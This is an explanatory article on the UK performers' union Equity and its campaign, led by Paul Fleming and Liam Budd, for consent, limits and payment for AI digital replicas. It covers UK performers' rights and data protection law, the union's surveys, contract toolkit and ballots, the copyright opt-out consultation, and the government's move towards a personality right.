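# Paul Fleming and Liam Budd of Equity UK on AI

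## Equity, its two spokesmen and the rights performers had

Equity is the British trade union for performers, including actors, singers, dancers, comedians, models, voice artists and stunt performers, and for many of the people who work alongside them, such as directors, designers and stage managers. Paul W Fleming is its general secretary, and Liam Budd, an Equity official, has led its work on artificial intelligence. Since 2022 both have campaigned over digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a real person's face, voice, body or movement. Whoever controls a replica can make it perform things the person never did, so performers may lose work to copies of themselves. In 2022, British law gave performers no dependable way to forbid these copies or charge for them.

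Equity was founded in 1930. *Stop AI Stealing the Show* (2022), the report that set out its campaign on AI, put its membership at over 47,000. By 2025 it had 50,000 members, more than any other union in the culture sector, according to Rodgers in *Equity's Paul W Fleming*. In October 2022 Fleming told peers on the Communications and Digital Committee (*A creative future*, 2022) that the union estimated 80 to 90 per cent of its members earned less than £20,000 a year from the industry. Many subsidise their theatre work with dull but decently paid jobs such as radio jingles, and he said that synthetic voices had already taken over some of the jingles.

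Equity is strongest in film and television, where it has agreements with all the major producers and broadcasters. Fleming said in 2022 and again in 2025 that 95 per cent of British film and television is made on a union agreement. The agreements also provide royalties and other secondary payments after the job is over, and the union's distribution service paid performers more than £59.1 million of these between late 2017 and March 2022.

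Equity has a much weaker hold in video games and advertising than in television drama, so voice actors there have far less union protection. In December 2021 it reached what it called the first UK agreement on voice work for video games, with the studio OMUK. Yet Fleming told Rodgers in 2025 that "not a single video game is on a collective agreement". Both statements can be true if Fleming meant the companies that make games, not the studios they hire to record voices.

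### Fleming and Budd

Fleming was an organiser for another union, Community, before he joined Equity's staff in 2011. By the end of that decade he was organising its members in central London's theatres. He was also a Labour councillor in Southwark. According to Cliffipedia's *Paul W. Fleming*, he was elected general secretary in July 2020 with 69 per cent of the vote, on a turnout of 16 per cent. The Independent's *Leader of performing arts union Equity re-elected for second term* reported that he won a second five-year term in May 2025, beating Riky Ash, a stuntman, by 81 per cent to 19. Turnout was 12.5 per cent.

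As general secretary, Fleming is the union's elected head. He puts its case to ministers and committees and has been the public face of its negotiations with Pact, the trade body of UK film and television producers. He often presents AI as one in a long line of new technologies. He told peers that the first Equity general secretary to appear before a select committee did so in 1931, when the union's annual report discussed the threats and opportunities of recorded theatre and the rise of Hollywood.

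Before joining Equity, Budd was a policy manager at the Incorporated Society of Musicians and a political adviser for the Labour Party. In June 2022, when UKTN interviewed him about the Stop AI Stealing the Show campaign (*Stop AI Stealing the Show*, 2022), he was a policy officer working to persuade the government to strengthen performers' rights. The Last Human Voice's podcast episode *A united front* introduced him as industrial officer for audio and new media. By December 2024, when he appeared before MPs, he was industrial official for recorded media.

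The word "industrial" in Budd's later titles means that his job is to deal with employers, whereas a policy officer's is to lobby. According to his profile at the University of Reading, he resolves workplace disputes, negotiates and enforces Equity's agreements, and organises members who work in voiceover, audiobooks, radio commercials, video games, virtual reality and digital cloning. Apart from video games and some radio, performers in these trades mainly sell a recorded voice or a scan. Budd kept lobbying after he changed jobs, and his evidence to MPs combined demands for new law with reports on negotiations with employers.

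### What the law covered

The main statute is the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Besides the copyright that belongs to authors and producers, it gives performers rights of their own. A performer can refuse to let anyone record a live performance, and can control what happens to the recording afterwards, including who copies it. Equity argued in 2022 that neither power covers AI-generated imitations. Software trained on a performer's voice produces new speech in that voice without recording her or, on Equity's reading, copying a recording of her. The result is a soundalike, and the Act has never prohibited imitating a performer.

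That omission was deliberate. Mathilde Pavis, a legal scholar whose proposals Equity had adopted in its 2022 report, told MPs in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *British film and high-end television 2* (2024) that the legislators of the 1960s and 1980s had considered imitation. The worst they could picture, she said, was a tribute act, which threatened nobody's living and might even flatter the original performer. The version of her remedy that Equity endorsed would amend the Act so that synthesising a live performance counts as recording it and synthesising a recording counts as copying it.

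Performers also have moral rights, meaning the right to be named and to object to harmful distortion of a performance. In the UK these covered only the sound of a performance, so a screen actor had them for her voice but not her face. The Beijing Treaty, which Britain had signed but not ratified, would extend them to audiovisual performances.

Fleming described performers' legal position more starkly than his own union's report had. "Laurence Olivier's 'Hamlet' is not protected, not really," he told the peers. That overstates the weakness of the 1988 Act, which does let performers control recordings of their work, but it is fairer as a complaint about imitations and about moral rights on screen. Ministers, by contrast, described performers' protections as "strong" and the wider framework as among the best in the world, in an answer to a Lords question reproduced by Parallel Parliament. The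 question had asked specifically about AI-made performances, and on that point ministers mentioned only keeping the law under review.

Beyond the 1988 Act, Pavis told MPs, a performer has to rely on laws that Parliament wrote for other purposes. Data protection law covers a voice or a face because each is personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Contract law covers whatever the performer and the producer agreed, and the state barely regulates those agreements. Performers have no general right to their own image that would cover what the other laws leave out. She called the legal framework a patchwork whose pieces "do not speak to each other well".

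Four years after Equity's report, *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026), a commentary from the commercial law firm CMS, found much the same gaps. This supports the account given by Pavis, whose closeness to Equity's campaign might count against her as a witness. The commentary also cited the government's March 2026 report as confirming that the UK has no general image or personality right. The argument is now mostly about whether to create one, which Equity has sought since 2022.

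### One cloned voice, layer by layer

Suppose a voice actor read a dozen audiobooks for a publisher ten years ago. A software company now uses those recordings to clone her voice and sells the clone to other publishers.

The actor's legal position is strongest at the first step, when the company copies the recordings into a dataset. Performers' rights govern the copying of recordings, and Pavis told MPs that mining protected material without consent is unlawful in the UK unless the purpose is non-commercial. But the actor may no longer hold the right. Budd explained at the same hearing that performers typically assign or license their rights to the producer. If she did that, the publisher may be the only party that can complain, and it may also be the one that sold the recordings.

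Much therefore depends on what she signed. If the contract transferred her rights only for the audiobooks, the publisher did not acquire the right to license a clone. If it contained a buy-out clause, she may have permanently given up all her rights for every technology "known today or coming in the future", which Pavis gave as typical wording. Such a clause could authorise the clone even though nobody in the studio had imagined one. Pavis said these clauses were becoming standard and wanted the law to make them unenforceable.

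Next the company adjusts a speech model on the dataset until the model reproduces the actor's accent, pitch and phrasing. Pavis and Lees, in *AI human avatars*, point out that the finished model is a lasting asset that can produce imitations at scale, and that its ownership is unclear. The company will probably claim it through copyright, contract or trade secrecy. The actor can reply that the model contains her biometric data and so falls under data protection law, which lets her demand to know what the company holds and challenge its grounds for using it. This may be her best recourse if she has signed her performers' rights away. But data protection law regulates how organisations handle information about people, and does not make a voice property that its owner can license for a fee. Lawyers also have not settled how to weigh the company's commercial rights in the model against the actor's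 privacy.

The clone then reads a book the actor has never opened. Performers' rights don't cover this, because she never performed the text and so no recording of her performing it exists. Copyright protects the book and the old recordings, but not her identity. She might sue for passing off, the claim against a trader who misleads the public into thinking that someone else has endorsed or supplied the goods. CMS notes that this rarely helps anyone except well-known artists with a commercial reputation, and that a voice is hard to protect as a trade mark. Pavis suggested that if the company trained its model on unlicensed recordings, the infringement may extend to whatever the model produces, but she said the law on this was unclear.

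Something similar happened in early 2025, when the Scottish train operator ScotRail introduced an AI voice for its announcements, supplied by ReadSpeaker. Pavis and Lees say it was a clone of the actor Gayanne Potter's voice, and that she neither knew about this use nor agreed to it. They describe ScotRail as facing possible litigation but do not say which claim would succeed, and that would be hard to predict from the law as they describe it.

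### Agreements and ballots

The contract is the only one of these layers that a union can change without waiting for Parliament. It does so through a collective agreement, which sets minimum pay and conditions. These terms take effect by being incorporated into each performer's own contract, and an actor with a good agent can still bargain for more. Equity's agreements with Pact work this way, and Screen Daily's *Equity AI ballot* noted that the two sides had last negotiated them in 2021. A clause requiring consent and payment for a replica would end the buy-out problem for every actor on such a contract. It would not bind a stranger who takes recordings from the internet, since the stranger has signed no agreement.

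Fleming preferred bargaining on principle. Speaking to the peers in 2022, he opposed a system of payments fixed by statute and said that bargaining was more flexible and had won British performers much better royalties than their colleagues in continental Europe receive. He gave no figures for that comparison. He wanted Parliament to provide a legal floor to bargain from. His case for bargaining was weaker for games companies and others not used to dealing with unions, and for them he wanted a firmer rule, a statutory duty to pay performers in some form, which would give those companies a reason to negotiate.

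An agreement starts with a claim, the list of improvements the union wants. Officials negotiate on it, and the union may put any resulting offer to its members. Equity did so in November 2026, when almost 8,000 members received a vote on terms reached with Pact, according to *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026). It was the first time that all featured artists and stunt performers could vote on such a deal.

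If talks stall, the union can threaten industrial action. This can be a strike, which stops work altogether, or action short of a strike, in which people keep working but refuse a particular task. Performers could refuse digital scanning, which captures their face or body on set as data that can be used to make a replica. Refusing to be scanned harms a production much less than a walkout would, and harms the performer less too, while denying the producer the data needed for a replica.

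Refusing to be scanned is still legally risky. An actor whose contract requires scanning breaches it if she refuses. A union that urges her to refuse is inducing that breach, and the producer could ordinarily sue the union for it. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 protects the union from that claim only if it has first won a ballot that follows statutory rules, including those on notice to employers and independent scrutiny. The Act also restricts the dismissal of employees who join properly balloted action, though this may give freelance performers little protection.

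An indicative ballot meets none of these conditions. It is the union's own test of opinion and gives no legal cover, however large the majority. Equity held one in December 2025 on refusing to be scanned. Televisual's *Equity to ballot members on AI protections* explained that members who acted on the result would not have been legally protected, and that a statutory ballot was only a possible next step.

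A union might still want the informal vote first, because the formal one is easy to lose. At the time, a statutory ballot was valid only if at least half of those entitled to vote did so, and turnout in both of Fleming's elections had been far below that. Members could also vote only by post. Freshfields, a law firm, reports that the government considers the postal rule outdated, thinks it lowers turnout and plans to allow electronic voting. An indicative ballot lets a union find out whether enough members will vote, and gives its negotiators a figure to take back to the employers.

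## Consent and pay for digital copies of performers

Equity surveyed its members about AI four years before it asked them about refusing to be scanned. It published the results in April 2022, when it launched its Stop AI Stealing the Show campaign. BroadwayWorld's *Equity Launches Campaign Against AI* (2022) described the campaign as being against the use of AI, but Budd told UKTN two months later that the union supported innovation and thought AI could bring benefits if companies used it "ethically and responsibly".

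Budd later asked for "active consent, limited usage and fair remuneration" in a statement to the Bristol Academy of Voice Acting, which its founder Melissa Thom quoted in an article on the voiceover trade. Under these terms, performers should know what a copy is for and agree to it, their agreement should cover only that use, and they should be paid for it. Fleming similarly centred the union's argument on transparency, consent and remuneration in the Morning Star in 2025.

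Equity would have found it hard to oppose cloning outright, because some of its members were making money from it. A 2022 column in the NZ Herald described how start-ups hire actors to record hours of audio, then turn the recordings into synthetic voices for hire. One firm's catalogue included a voice called Malik, described as "warm, soothing, urban". In his 2022 evidence to the UK Parliament, Fleming called this kind of work a growing area for members. In its campaign report, Equity added that performers with replicas could appear in several productions at once, and that the technology might open more jobs to deaf and disabled members.

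### Secrecy and one-off fees

Budd objected to the terms on which performers did this work. He told the theatre newspaper The Stage that the contracts were "a huge problem", ArtsProfessional reported. Clients were often vague about how they would use a recording, and asked performers to sign away their rights for ever.

In 2022, members wrote to Equity about their experiences with AI voice work. One had won a job as a synthetic voice for a very large computer and phone company, but nobody would name the client until the actor signed a contract giving up all rights. "Because of secrecy, there was no one to negotiate," the actor wrote. Another took a job that turned out to be a voice synthesis recording, and said nobody had explained what it was for. A third grew suspicious when an AI company asked for 30 minutes of unpaid narration in various styles as an audition.

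Non-disclosure agreements made this worse, because performers had to sign them before learning what the job was. Equity told ArtsProfessional in 2023 that some artists had recorded their voices for AI developers as "research" and later found they had assigned their rights to a client who could use their voices, or copies of them, commercially.

In his 2023 article for voice actors, Budd wrote that clients typically offered a single payment, though they might use the voice forever and on thousands of projects. Equity had no set rates for AI voice work and could only offer members general guidance on whatever a client proposed.

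Other performers did not think they had signed anything that allowed the use. The campaign report cited the Canadian voice actor Bev Standing, who sued TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. She alleged that it had taken recordings she made for a translation job and turned them into a popular feature of the app.

### What 430 members could tell the union

Equity's survey ran from 30 November 2021 to 4 January 2022 and received 430 responses. Of the respondents, 65 per cent thought AI threatened jobs in the performing arts, rising to 93 per cent among audio artists. Among all respondents, 93 per cent wanted new legal protection against the use of AI to reproduce a performance without the performer's consent. Just over a third had seen advertisements for work involving AI, and 18 per cent had done such work. Of those who had done it, 79 per cent felt they had not fully understood their rights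 before signing.

The respondents chose to answer, and performers worried about AI had more reason to do so than those who had never thought about it. They also made up less than one per cent of the membership. The 79 per cent comes to about 60 people, and Equity gave no number for the audio artists behind the 93 per cent. Budd spoke to The Stage of "audio artists who responded". In his article for voice actors, he left out that qualification and applied the figure to audio artists in general.

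So the survey cannot show how common bad contracts were or how many performers feared for their jobs. It is better evidence that the practices existed, because a few detailed accounts are enough to show that. The accounts also fit what Budd said about secrecy and open-ended rights.

In October 2026 Equity (2026) published a survey with over 2,100 respondents, about five times as many as the earlier survey. Among those whose voice or likeness had been digitally captured, only 13 per cent were confident that they would know how it was used and be happy with those uses. This question is more useful than whether AI is a threat, because it concerns something that has happened to the respondents. Support for a personality right, a legal right to control the use of one's appearance and voice, was 91 per cent. The larger sample does not remove the bias if worried members were again more likely to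 respond. The two surveys also cannot show a trend, because the published questions differ.

### Evidence of lost work

Budd told The Stage that the voice jobs most at risk were at the lower end of the trade: e-learning, automated telephone menus and call-waiting messages. This work is dull, but it can be a large part of a voice actor's income. He expected the threat to spread quickly to higher-end work. In June 2022 he passed on an estimate from Bradley Metrock, a voice technology executive, that the best synthetic voices would reach human levels within one to two years.

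In December 2024 he told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee that audio artists and supporting artists, the extras in film and television, were already competing with systems that companies had trained on performers' work without their consent. He said they were losing jobs and possible licensing income, in a workforce that often depends on secondary payments. He gave MPs no figures for either loss.

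Writing soon after the Hollywood actors' strike of 2023, Thom described a less drastic effect. She said synthetic voices were replacing actors in less skilled work, such as reading newspaper articles aloud, but some clients who had tried them came back to her to re-record. She expected actors capable of a fully nuanced performance to do well, which offers little comfort to those who make their living recording call-waiting messages. She was also judging the synthetic voices of the time.

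Equity and four other creators' organisations published a report called *Brave New World?* in January 2026. According to The Stage's *On the brink arts leaders ramp up warnings over AI use* (2026), it compiled surveys that the five had run separately between 2023 and 2025, and placed performers among those hit hardest by AI. Isabelle Doran, who runs the Association of Photographers, said in The Freelance's *ʻNo means no’* (2026) that the organisations released it then because the government was about to publish its own economic report and they were worried about what it would contain.

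Doran's figures for photographers were the most reliable. In 2025, 58 per cent of those surveyed had lost commissions to generative AI, and the average loss of turnover was £14,000. A follow-up in 2026 found the same share but an average loss of £35,000. Doran extrapolated this to £104 million across the association's 3,000 members, which is valid only if the members who did not answer had lost as much as those who did. Even so, asking people how much money they have lost measures the harm more directly than asking what they fear. A comparable figure for voice actors would have supported Budd's case better than the 93 per cent.

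In 2024, academics working with Equity and three other unions gathered evidence through workshops and surveys with 335 people, according to the Institute for the Future of Work. They concluded that generative AI was already having "profound impacts" on the creative economy, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Action needed to protect our creative future*. The academics came from outside the unions, but they too relied largely on what creative workers told them.

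Consent would not prevent all of these losses. If one actor freely licenses her voice, on good terms, to a company that makes telephone menus, every other actor who used to record such menus loses work to her clone without being asked for consent. Budd's three conditions protect the person whom a company copies. His 2023 article treated job displacement as a separate danger that needed "careful consideration", but offered no specific remedy.

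### The toolkit

Equity released its AI toolkit in June 2023, having drawn it up with the legal scholar Mathilde Pavis after a surge of requests from members. Walfisz (2023) reported in *How the UK's performers union is protecting actors against AI* that Budd called the toolkit's template contract "ground-breaking". The toolkit also had a vision statement on ethical uses of AI. Its three practical parts, which include the contract, each suit performers in a different position.

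The template contract was for performers who wanted to be cloned. Equity used "performance cloning" to mean making a synthetic performance from an artist's recorded performance, voice or likeness. The contract, which Budd had promised voice actors earlier that year, gave both sides a set of terms for commissioning such work. A performer who received a vague offer could use it to propose definite terms.

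A performer can add the model clauses to the contract for an ordinary job, such as a radio commercial, so that the client agrees not to clone the performance without her consent. The clauses matter most in trades where no union agreement sets the terms.

The take-down notice is a template letter that a performer can send to a website or platform already carrying AI content that infringes her rights. Lewis Silkin, a law firm that advises brands, called the law on imitations a grey area. The government had said that performers' rights applied whatever technology made the reproduction, but the firm thought this missed the point. The letter therefore has a stronger legal basis against a pirated recording than against a clone, although a performer might also demand that a company erase her personal data.

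Equity's guidance also listed questions for performers to ask before signing, including how far the client would use their voice or likeness, where the result would appear, and whether they would be paid more if the use grew. Equity advised performers to be wary of clients who wanted the work done in odd ways, such as over the phone.

The Morning Star reported that Pavis called the toolkit "a very good, but temporary, solution" until the government changed the law. A template binds a client only after the client signs it, and a client in a hurry can hire someone who has not sent one. Budd told MPs in December 2024 that members had been using the advice to assert their data protection and intellectual property rights, but he did not say how many clients had accepted the terms.

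### One recording under two contracts

This example and its prices are invented. A training company pays an actor £350 to spend a day recording a safety course. A year later, the company uses the recording to clone her voice and rents the clone to 40 customers for £500 a year each, bringing in £20,000 a year.

If she had signed a buy-out clause, she would get nothing beyond her £350. She could not object if the clone advertised a product she dislikes, and she might lose later jobs to it. Unless a court found the clause unenforceable or she could use data protection law, she would have little to bargain with.

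If the clause had limited the company to the safety course, the company would have had to tell the performer what else it wanted to do and get her consent. She could have refused, or licensed the clone for telephone menus for one year at £2,000, a tenth of the rental income. The Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance, which represents Australian performers, recommends similar wording for television commercials in *Protecting performers’ image and work from unauthorised AI use*. Under that wording, the client may use the performer's recordings, name, voice and likeness only for the agreed project, and needs her prior written consent for anything else, including a digital replica.

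If the company went ahead without asking her, she could sue it for breach of contract without having to prove that a clone counts as a copy of a recording, the point on which the statute is weakest. But the contract binds only the training company, not its 40 customers or anyone it passed the files to.

A more detailed clause can close some of these gaps. The contract rider from the US National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA, 2026) bars the client from selling or transferring the original files for AI use without the performer's knowledge and consent. It also forbids blending the performer's voice with others, even if nobody could recognise it. Without that term, a company could combine ten actors' voices into a new one and deny that it had copied any of them.

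### Companies that say they already ask

Three companies told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee in December 2024 that they already worked with consent. Benjamin Field's Deep Fusion Films had licensed the voice of the late interviewer Michael Parkinson for the series *Virtually Parkinson*. Martin Adams co-founded Metaphysic, which had made Tom Hanks look 19 in the film *Here*. He said the company always used datasets with consent and permission.

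Nick Lynes of Flawless, whose software changes actors' lip movements and dialogue after filming, described the company's consent procedure. When a production wants a new line, the software generates it and an app sends it to the performer. She can see how it looks and press a button to agree, or record the line herself and send it back. Flawless also keeps a record of where its training data came from.

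All three had commercial reasons for this. Lynes said a company could not steal people's performances "and then sell it back to them". Field had found American studios too nervous to use AI, and said he won a development deal with one network partly because he had worked on guidelines with Pact and Equity. These firms had made consent part of their sales pitch, so their evidence shows that a business can run this way, but it is poor evidence of how other businesses behave. Field said he had licensed Parkinson's voice because he was an ethical producer, and that nothing obliged anyone else to do the same.

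He wanted Parliament to legislate fast. Lynes thought that dangerous while the technology was changing so quickly, and argued that strong unions and distributors' fear of copyright claims were already protecting the industry. Budd accepted part of this. He told MPs that film and television had the bargaining machinery to settle the matter, but that audio and video games mostly did not, and he thought performers there needed the law more.

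The two sides agreed less about old contracts than they seemed to. Budd asked for legal certainty that companies could not treat an old contract as permission to train AI. Lynes expected new laws to stop firms using a library of past performances to generate new ones without credit or payment. But "clean data", the phrase Lynes used, can mean data licensed from whoever owns the rights, and Budd reminded the committee that this is typically the producer. A company could license a whole archive and keep perfect records without contacting any of the actors in it. None of the three said whether they went back to performers in such cases.

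A producer could fairly claim to have bought all future uses of a performance if the fee reflected the risk, but neither side could have put a price on cloning in a contract from the 1990s. In 2022, Equity committed to seeking consent and payment for historic performances, even after a performer's death. It cited *Rogue One*, the 2016 Star Wars film that recreated the late Peter Cushing, for which it had worked with his estate to make sure the producers paid. According to Deadline's *UK Actors Union Threatens Court Action To BBC, ITV, Disney & Pact* (2025), Equity wrote to the four organisations in February 2025 about past and future uses of performances in AI, and threatened to go to court if they breached members' rights.

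It is harder to decide how specific consent must be. The terms in *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025), from the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA, generally prohibit blanket consent. They require a separate document with "reasonably specific details of the intended use" before a record company releases a replica of a singer's voice. Consent is more specific in Flawless's app, where the performer approves the actual line. Yet approving a line is different from agreeing to the training of the model that produced it. Nobody can list all the future uses of a general model, so a performer who insists on specific consent may have to refuse training altogether, or agree to something close to the blanket permission Budd objected to.

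Lynes did not explain what happens to an actor who declines both to press the button and to record the line. Tom Hanks can refuse and still work, but some performers cannot afford to refuse. In Equity's 2026 survey, 48 per cent of respondents earned under £10,000 a year from performing, and 62 per cent needed other work to pay their bills. For them, even a clear, specific consent form may amount to a condition of getting the job.

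Adams partly acknowledged this when he told MPs that ordinary individuals needed firm legal protection more than film stars did. He also endorsed a rule, won by SAG-AFTRA, that a production using an actor's scan pays her as if she had come back for a reshoot. This removes much of the producer's incentive to pressure her to consent, because the copy saves travel and scheduling but not her fee. The rule would be difficult to apply to call-waiting messages, where companies usually use a clone to save on the fee.

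Field proposed a certification scheme, which he was discussing with BAFTA, the British film and television academy. Broadcasters would accept only programmes that met the scheme's rules, including informed consent. Television actors, at least, would then no longer have to negotiate for that term individually. Pavis warned the committee that there were no comparable guidelines for advertising and video games, where many actors work to pay for their work in independent film.

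## Copyright, personal data and a right to one's likeness

Contracts and certification schemes bind only the companies that accept them, so Equity wanted new law to cover the rest. In its 2022 campaign report, Equity asked the government to extend performers' rights to synthetic imitations, implement the Beijing Treaty and create an image right modelled on Guernsey's. It also wanted parts of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which Britain had supported as a member state and then declined to adopt. These would have required companies to tell performers how their work was being used and what it earned, and let performers claim more if their original fee proved far too low.

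When Budd appeared before the Culture, Media and Sport Committee in December 2024, he repeated the requests for an image right and the treaty. He also asked for moral rights that performers could not waive, so that producers could not remove them by contract, and wanted the authorities to enforce data protection law and clarify how it fitted with intellectual property. His firmest demand was that ministers abandon any idea of an opt-out exception, which he called "catastrophic for the industry". Equity had not made that demand in 2022.

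An opt-out exception would let AI developers train on protected works unless the rights holder objected. The EU already had one, in the same 2019 directive. Equity had asked only for that directive's chapter on fair pay, so Budd's position was consistent with the earlier report. Mathilde Pavis, sitting beside him, called Britain's failure to adopt the exception "a blessing in disguise".

### The opt-out exception

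The government opened a consultation on copyright and AI six days after the hearing, with the opt-out exception as its preferred option. Ministers said developers and rights holders disagreed about how copyright applied to training, and that the uncertainty was discouraging investment in both industries. If British rules were too strict, developers could train their models abroad. The exception would give developers lawful access to large amounts of material, while the opt-out was supposed to leave rights holders enough control to charge for their work. Ministers also proposed that developers disclose more about what they had trained on.

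Developers also argued that a large model learns from billions of pages and images, and that nobody could trace all the people who made them, let alone negotiate with each one. OpenAI had told a Lords committee that it would be impossible to train leading models without copyrighted material. The trade body techUK backed the opt-out, and Google wanted an exception that covered commercial training as well as research. MPs heard about both positions from an opponent, Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained, which certifies AI companies that license their training data.

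Newton-Rex told them that opting out does not work because rights holders don't control all the legal copies of their work. An actor could block AI companies from her website, but her showreel might also be on a casting site and a broadcaster's page. He also said most people miss the chance to opt out when they have one. Pavis said studies in the EU were finding that companies scraped material even after rights holders had opted out.

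Pavis also thought the exception would probably breach treaties that bind the UK. Under their three-step test, an exception to copyright must be limited to special cases, not conflict with the normal ways of making money from a work, and not unreasonably harm the rights holder. Companies now sell licences for AI training, so an exception that spares developers from buying one could well fail the test. But the EU adopted its own exception despite being bound by the same test.

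Budd said people in the debate concentrated on copyright owners and often forgot performers. Performers usually hand their rights to the producer, so the producer would decide whether to opt out under the exception, or whether to sell a licence under the existing law. BECS, which collects royalties for audiovisual performers, later argued that performers themselves must be able to decide whether developers train on their work, and must be fairly paid if developers do so.

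Nick Lynes of Flawless warned MPs against legislating too fast. He was counting on the courts to decide how copyright applied to training, though the cases might never answer the question. Waiting suited Flawless, which already kept records of its training data. Benjamin Field replied to Lynes that industry bodies had spent 18 months to two years agreeing on their principles and now wanted legislation to back them up.

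### Whether developers stole the work

Fleming put the case more sharply than Budd. Soon after his re-election in 2025, he told Rodgers, in an interview for PoliticsHome's magazine The House, that developers had "stolen our members' work" and that Labour wanted to "legalise that theft". He reasoned that the law already let developers license performers' work, but they were not doing so, and since their products existed anyway, they must have taken the material without permission. In September he wrote in the Morning Star of "industrial-scale theft".

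He also complained that nobody had explained why the change was necessary. The government had given its reasons in the consultation, even if he found them unconvincing. He praised the Conservatives for dropping the proposal that Labour had taken up, but the Conservative version, announced in 2022, was worse for rights holders because it did not let them opt out.

The correct legal term is copyright infringement, not "theft". Under the Theft Act 1968, a thief dishonestly takes someone else's property, intending to deprive them of it permanently. A developer who copies a film leaves the producer with both the film and the copyright. Infringement is usually a matter for the civil courts, although some commercial dealing in infringing copies is a crime.

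Fleming's underlying claim, that developers "have broken the law", is harder to dismiss. Newton-Rex agreed with Pavis that commercial training without a licence was unlawful in Britain. He thought Google had tacitly admitted this by asking for an exception, though a company might also ask for one to settle a disagreement about the law.

British copyright law applies to copying in Britain, but developers can train elsewhere. Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, in the High Court in London. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim over training because it could not show that the training had happened in the UK. In November 2025 the judge ruled that the finished model was not an infringing copy, since it did not store Getty's photographs. Getty obtained permission to appeal. On that ruling, a developer could copy thousands of British performances abroad without a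 licence and offer the resulting model in Britain without infringing British copyright. Lynes hoped that courts would settle the question, but the judge did not have to decide whether training in Britain was lawful.

Talk of theft also obscures the difference between training on works and copying a person. A model trained on thousands of films may never produce a recognisable actor. Copying one actor takes much less material, and Martin Adams of Metaphysic told MPs that the amount was falling. Stopping unlicensed training would not prevent such copying, because a company could license every file in its training data and still use the model to clone someone who had never agreed to it. A right over one's likeness would not make developers pay for the films they train on.

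Jassa Ahluwalia applied the word "theft" to people's likenesses at Equity's conference in May 2026. He was moving a motion on digital replicas, which delegates passed unanimously, according to the Morning Star's *Tax reliefs for AI companies with union agreements 'potentially transformative'* (2026). His use of the word is further from the law than Fleming's, because nobody in Britain owns their voice or face as property, which Equity was asking Parliament to change.

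### Asking companies what data they hold

In October 2025 Fleming told the Guardian that Equity would coordinate mass subject access requests, which existing law allows, to find out whether companies had used members' data in AI content without consent.

Anyone can make a subject access request by asking an organisation, in writing or otherwise, what personal data it holds about them. The request is normally free, and the organisation has a month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. If it holds their data, it must give them a copy and explain what it is using the data for, who has received it and how long it expects to keep it. If they did not supply the data themselves, it must also tell them whatever it knows about where the data came from. A voice actor might learn from this that a publisher had sold her audiobook recordings. She could then object to the use, ask the organisation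 to erase the recordings, complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, or go to court.

Fleming said that individual members' requests had already led to talks with companies about compensation and use. That is plausible, because a company that cannot explain where it got a recording has good reason to settle. He hoped that technology companies and producers would sign collective agreements once a large number of requests made it too difficult to hold out.

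Using the requests as pressure could make them easier to refuse, because an organisation can reject a request that is "manifestly unfounded". The regulator's examples include a request meant only to cause disruption, and one that the sender offers to withdraw in return for some benefit. Equity would have a stronger case if each member had her own reason to suspect that the company was using her data, and wanted to know whether it was.

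A company can also withhold some information to protect trade secrets or other people's privacy. It only has to search for data it controls, so an advertiser that rents a cloned voice may truthfully reply that it has no recordings of the actor. Lawyers still dispute whether a trained model contains personal data. Even a full answer brings the performer no money unless she can use it in a claim or a negotiation. In May 2026 Fleming told the Morning Star that individuals could enforce data protection law, but that unions had no "collective tool" to stop members losing work to AI products.

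### Briony Monroe and Tilly Norwood

Shortly before Fleming announced the plan, Equity said it was supporting Briony Monroe, a Scottish actor. Monroe believed that the company Xicoia had used her image to create Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated young woman it was promoting as an AI actress. Xicoia denied this. Its founder, Eline Van der Velden, had publicised the character at an industry event in Zurich that September. She defended it as a creative work not meant to replace a human being.

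A resemblance to Monroe does not prove that her photographs were used, because so many young actors have photographs online that almost any realistic invented face will look like one of them. A subject access request could show whether Xicoia held pictures of her. But companies often make characters with image generators trained by other companies. If Xicoia did this, it might have no pictures of Monroe even if the generator's developer had trained on them. Monroe would then have to ask the developer, which might be abroad and might be unable to find one person's photographs among billions.

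A right over her likeness might not help a performer if a character blended many faces. Fleming had told Rodgers about a related problem on film sets, where a producer can scan part of an artist to create a generic character. Nobody may notice, and the artist gets no continuing payment. A likeness right is most useful to someone the public can recognise in the copy. A contract that limits the use of the scan would better protect a performer who has contributed one feature of a blended face.

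### The government changes course

The government's consultation had also asked about people's likenesses, seeking views on whether to introduce personality rights or amend the existing performers' rights, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *AI, deepfakes and the protection of personality rights*. Budd had asked MPs for questions on performers' rights only days earlier. The Morning Star's *Creatives need a ‘regime of personality rights’ to protect them against AI* (2025) reported that Equity's conference voted in May 2025 to campaign for a "regime of personality rights" and against an exception for AI training. Ministers still would not commit themselves. In December 2025 they told the Lords that intervention "requires careful consideration", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Arts* (2025).

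In its March 2026 report, the government said that the opt-out exception was no longer its preferred approach and promised to explore a possible right covering digital replicas or personality. BECS welcomed both decisions but criticised the government's plan to watch the market, court cases and other countries' laws before going further. BECS called this plan "wait and see", a phrase Budd had used in a complaint about the government two years earlier. The government's change of position left the existing law in place, along with the problems over proof and overseas training that Getty had run into.

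Fleming was much warmer towards ministers when he spoke to the Morning Star at the May 2026 conference in Durham. He praised them for treating the union and its members as experts, and said he was "very confident" that they were serious about personality rights. A year earlier he had complained to Rodgers that Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary, had taken 200 days to give the three creative unions a 30-minute meeting.

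He also suggested that companies should have to use a union agreement to qualify for tax reliefs, and pointed to the reliefs for video games. A British games company can claim a credit of 34 per cent on up to 80 per cent of its core production costs, so a game that cost £1 million to make could qualify for a credit of up to £272,000 before tax. Few companies would give that up to avoid union terms for their voice actors. The condition would strengthen Equity's position in an industry where it has little bargaining power, and ministers could impose it without first defining a likeness. It would not affect companies that claim no relief, such as a business that makes telephone menus. Fleming thought that new rights for unions to enter workplaces would achieve more than complicated AI laws.

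By late August the government had promised a consultation on digital replicas. The JC, reporting on a separate campaign against voice cloning, quoted a spokesperson as saying it would look at how to address their harms "while protecting legitimate innovation". Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas*, attributed the move to sustained pressure from the entertainment industry.

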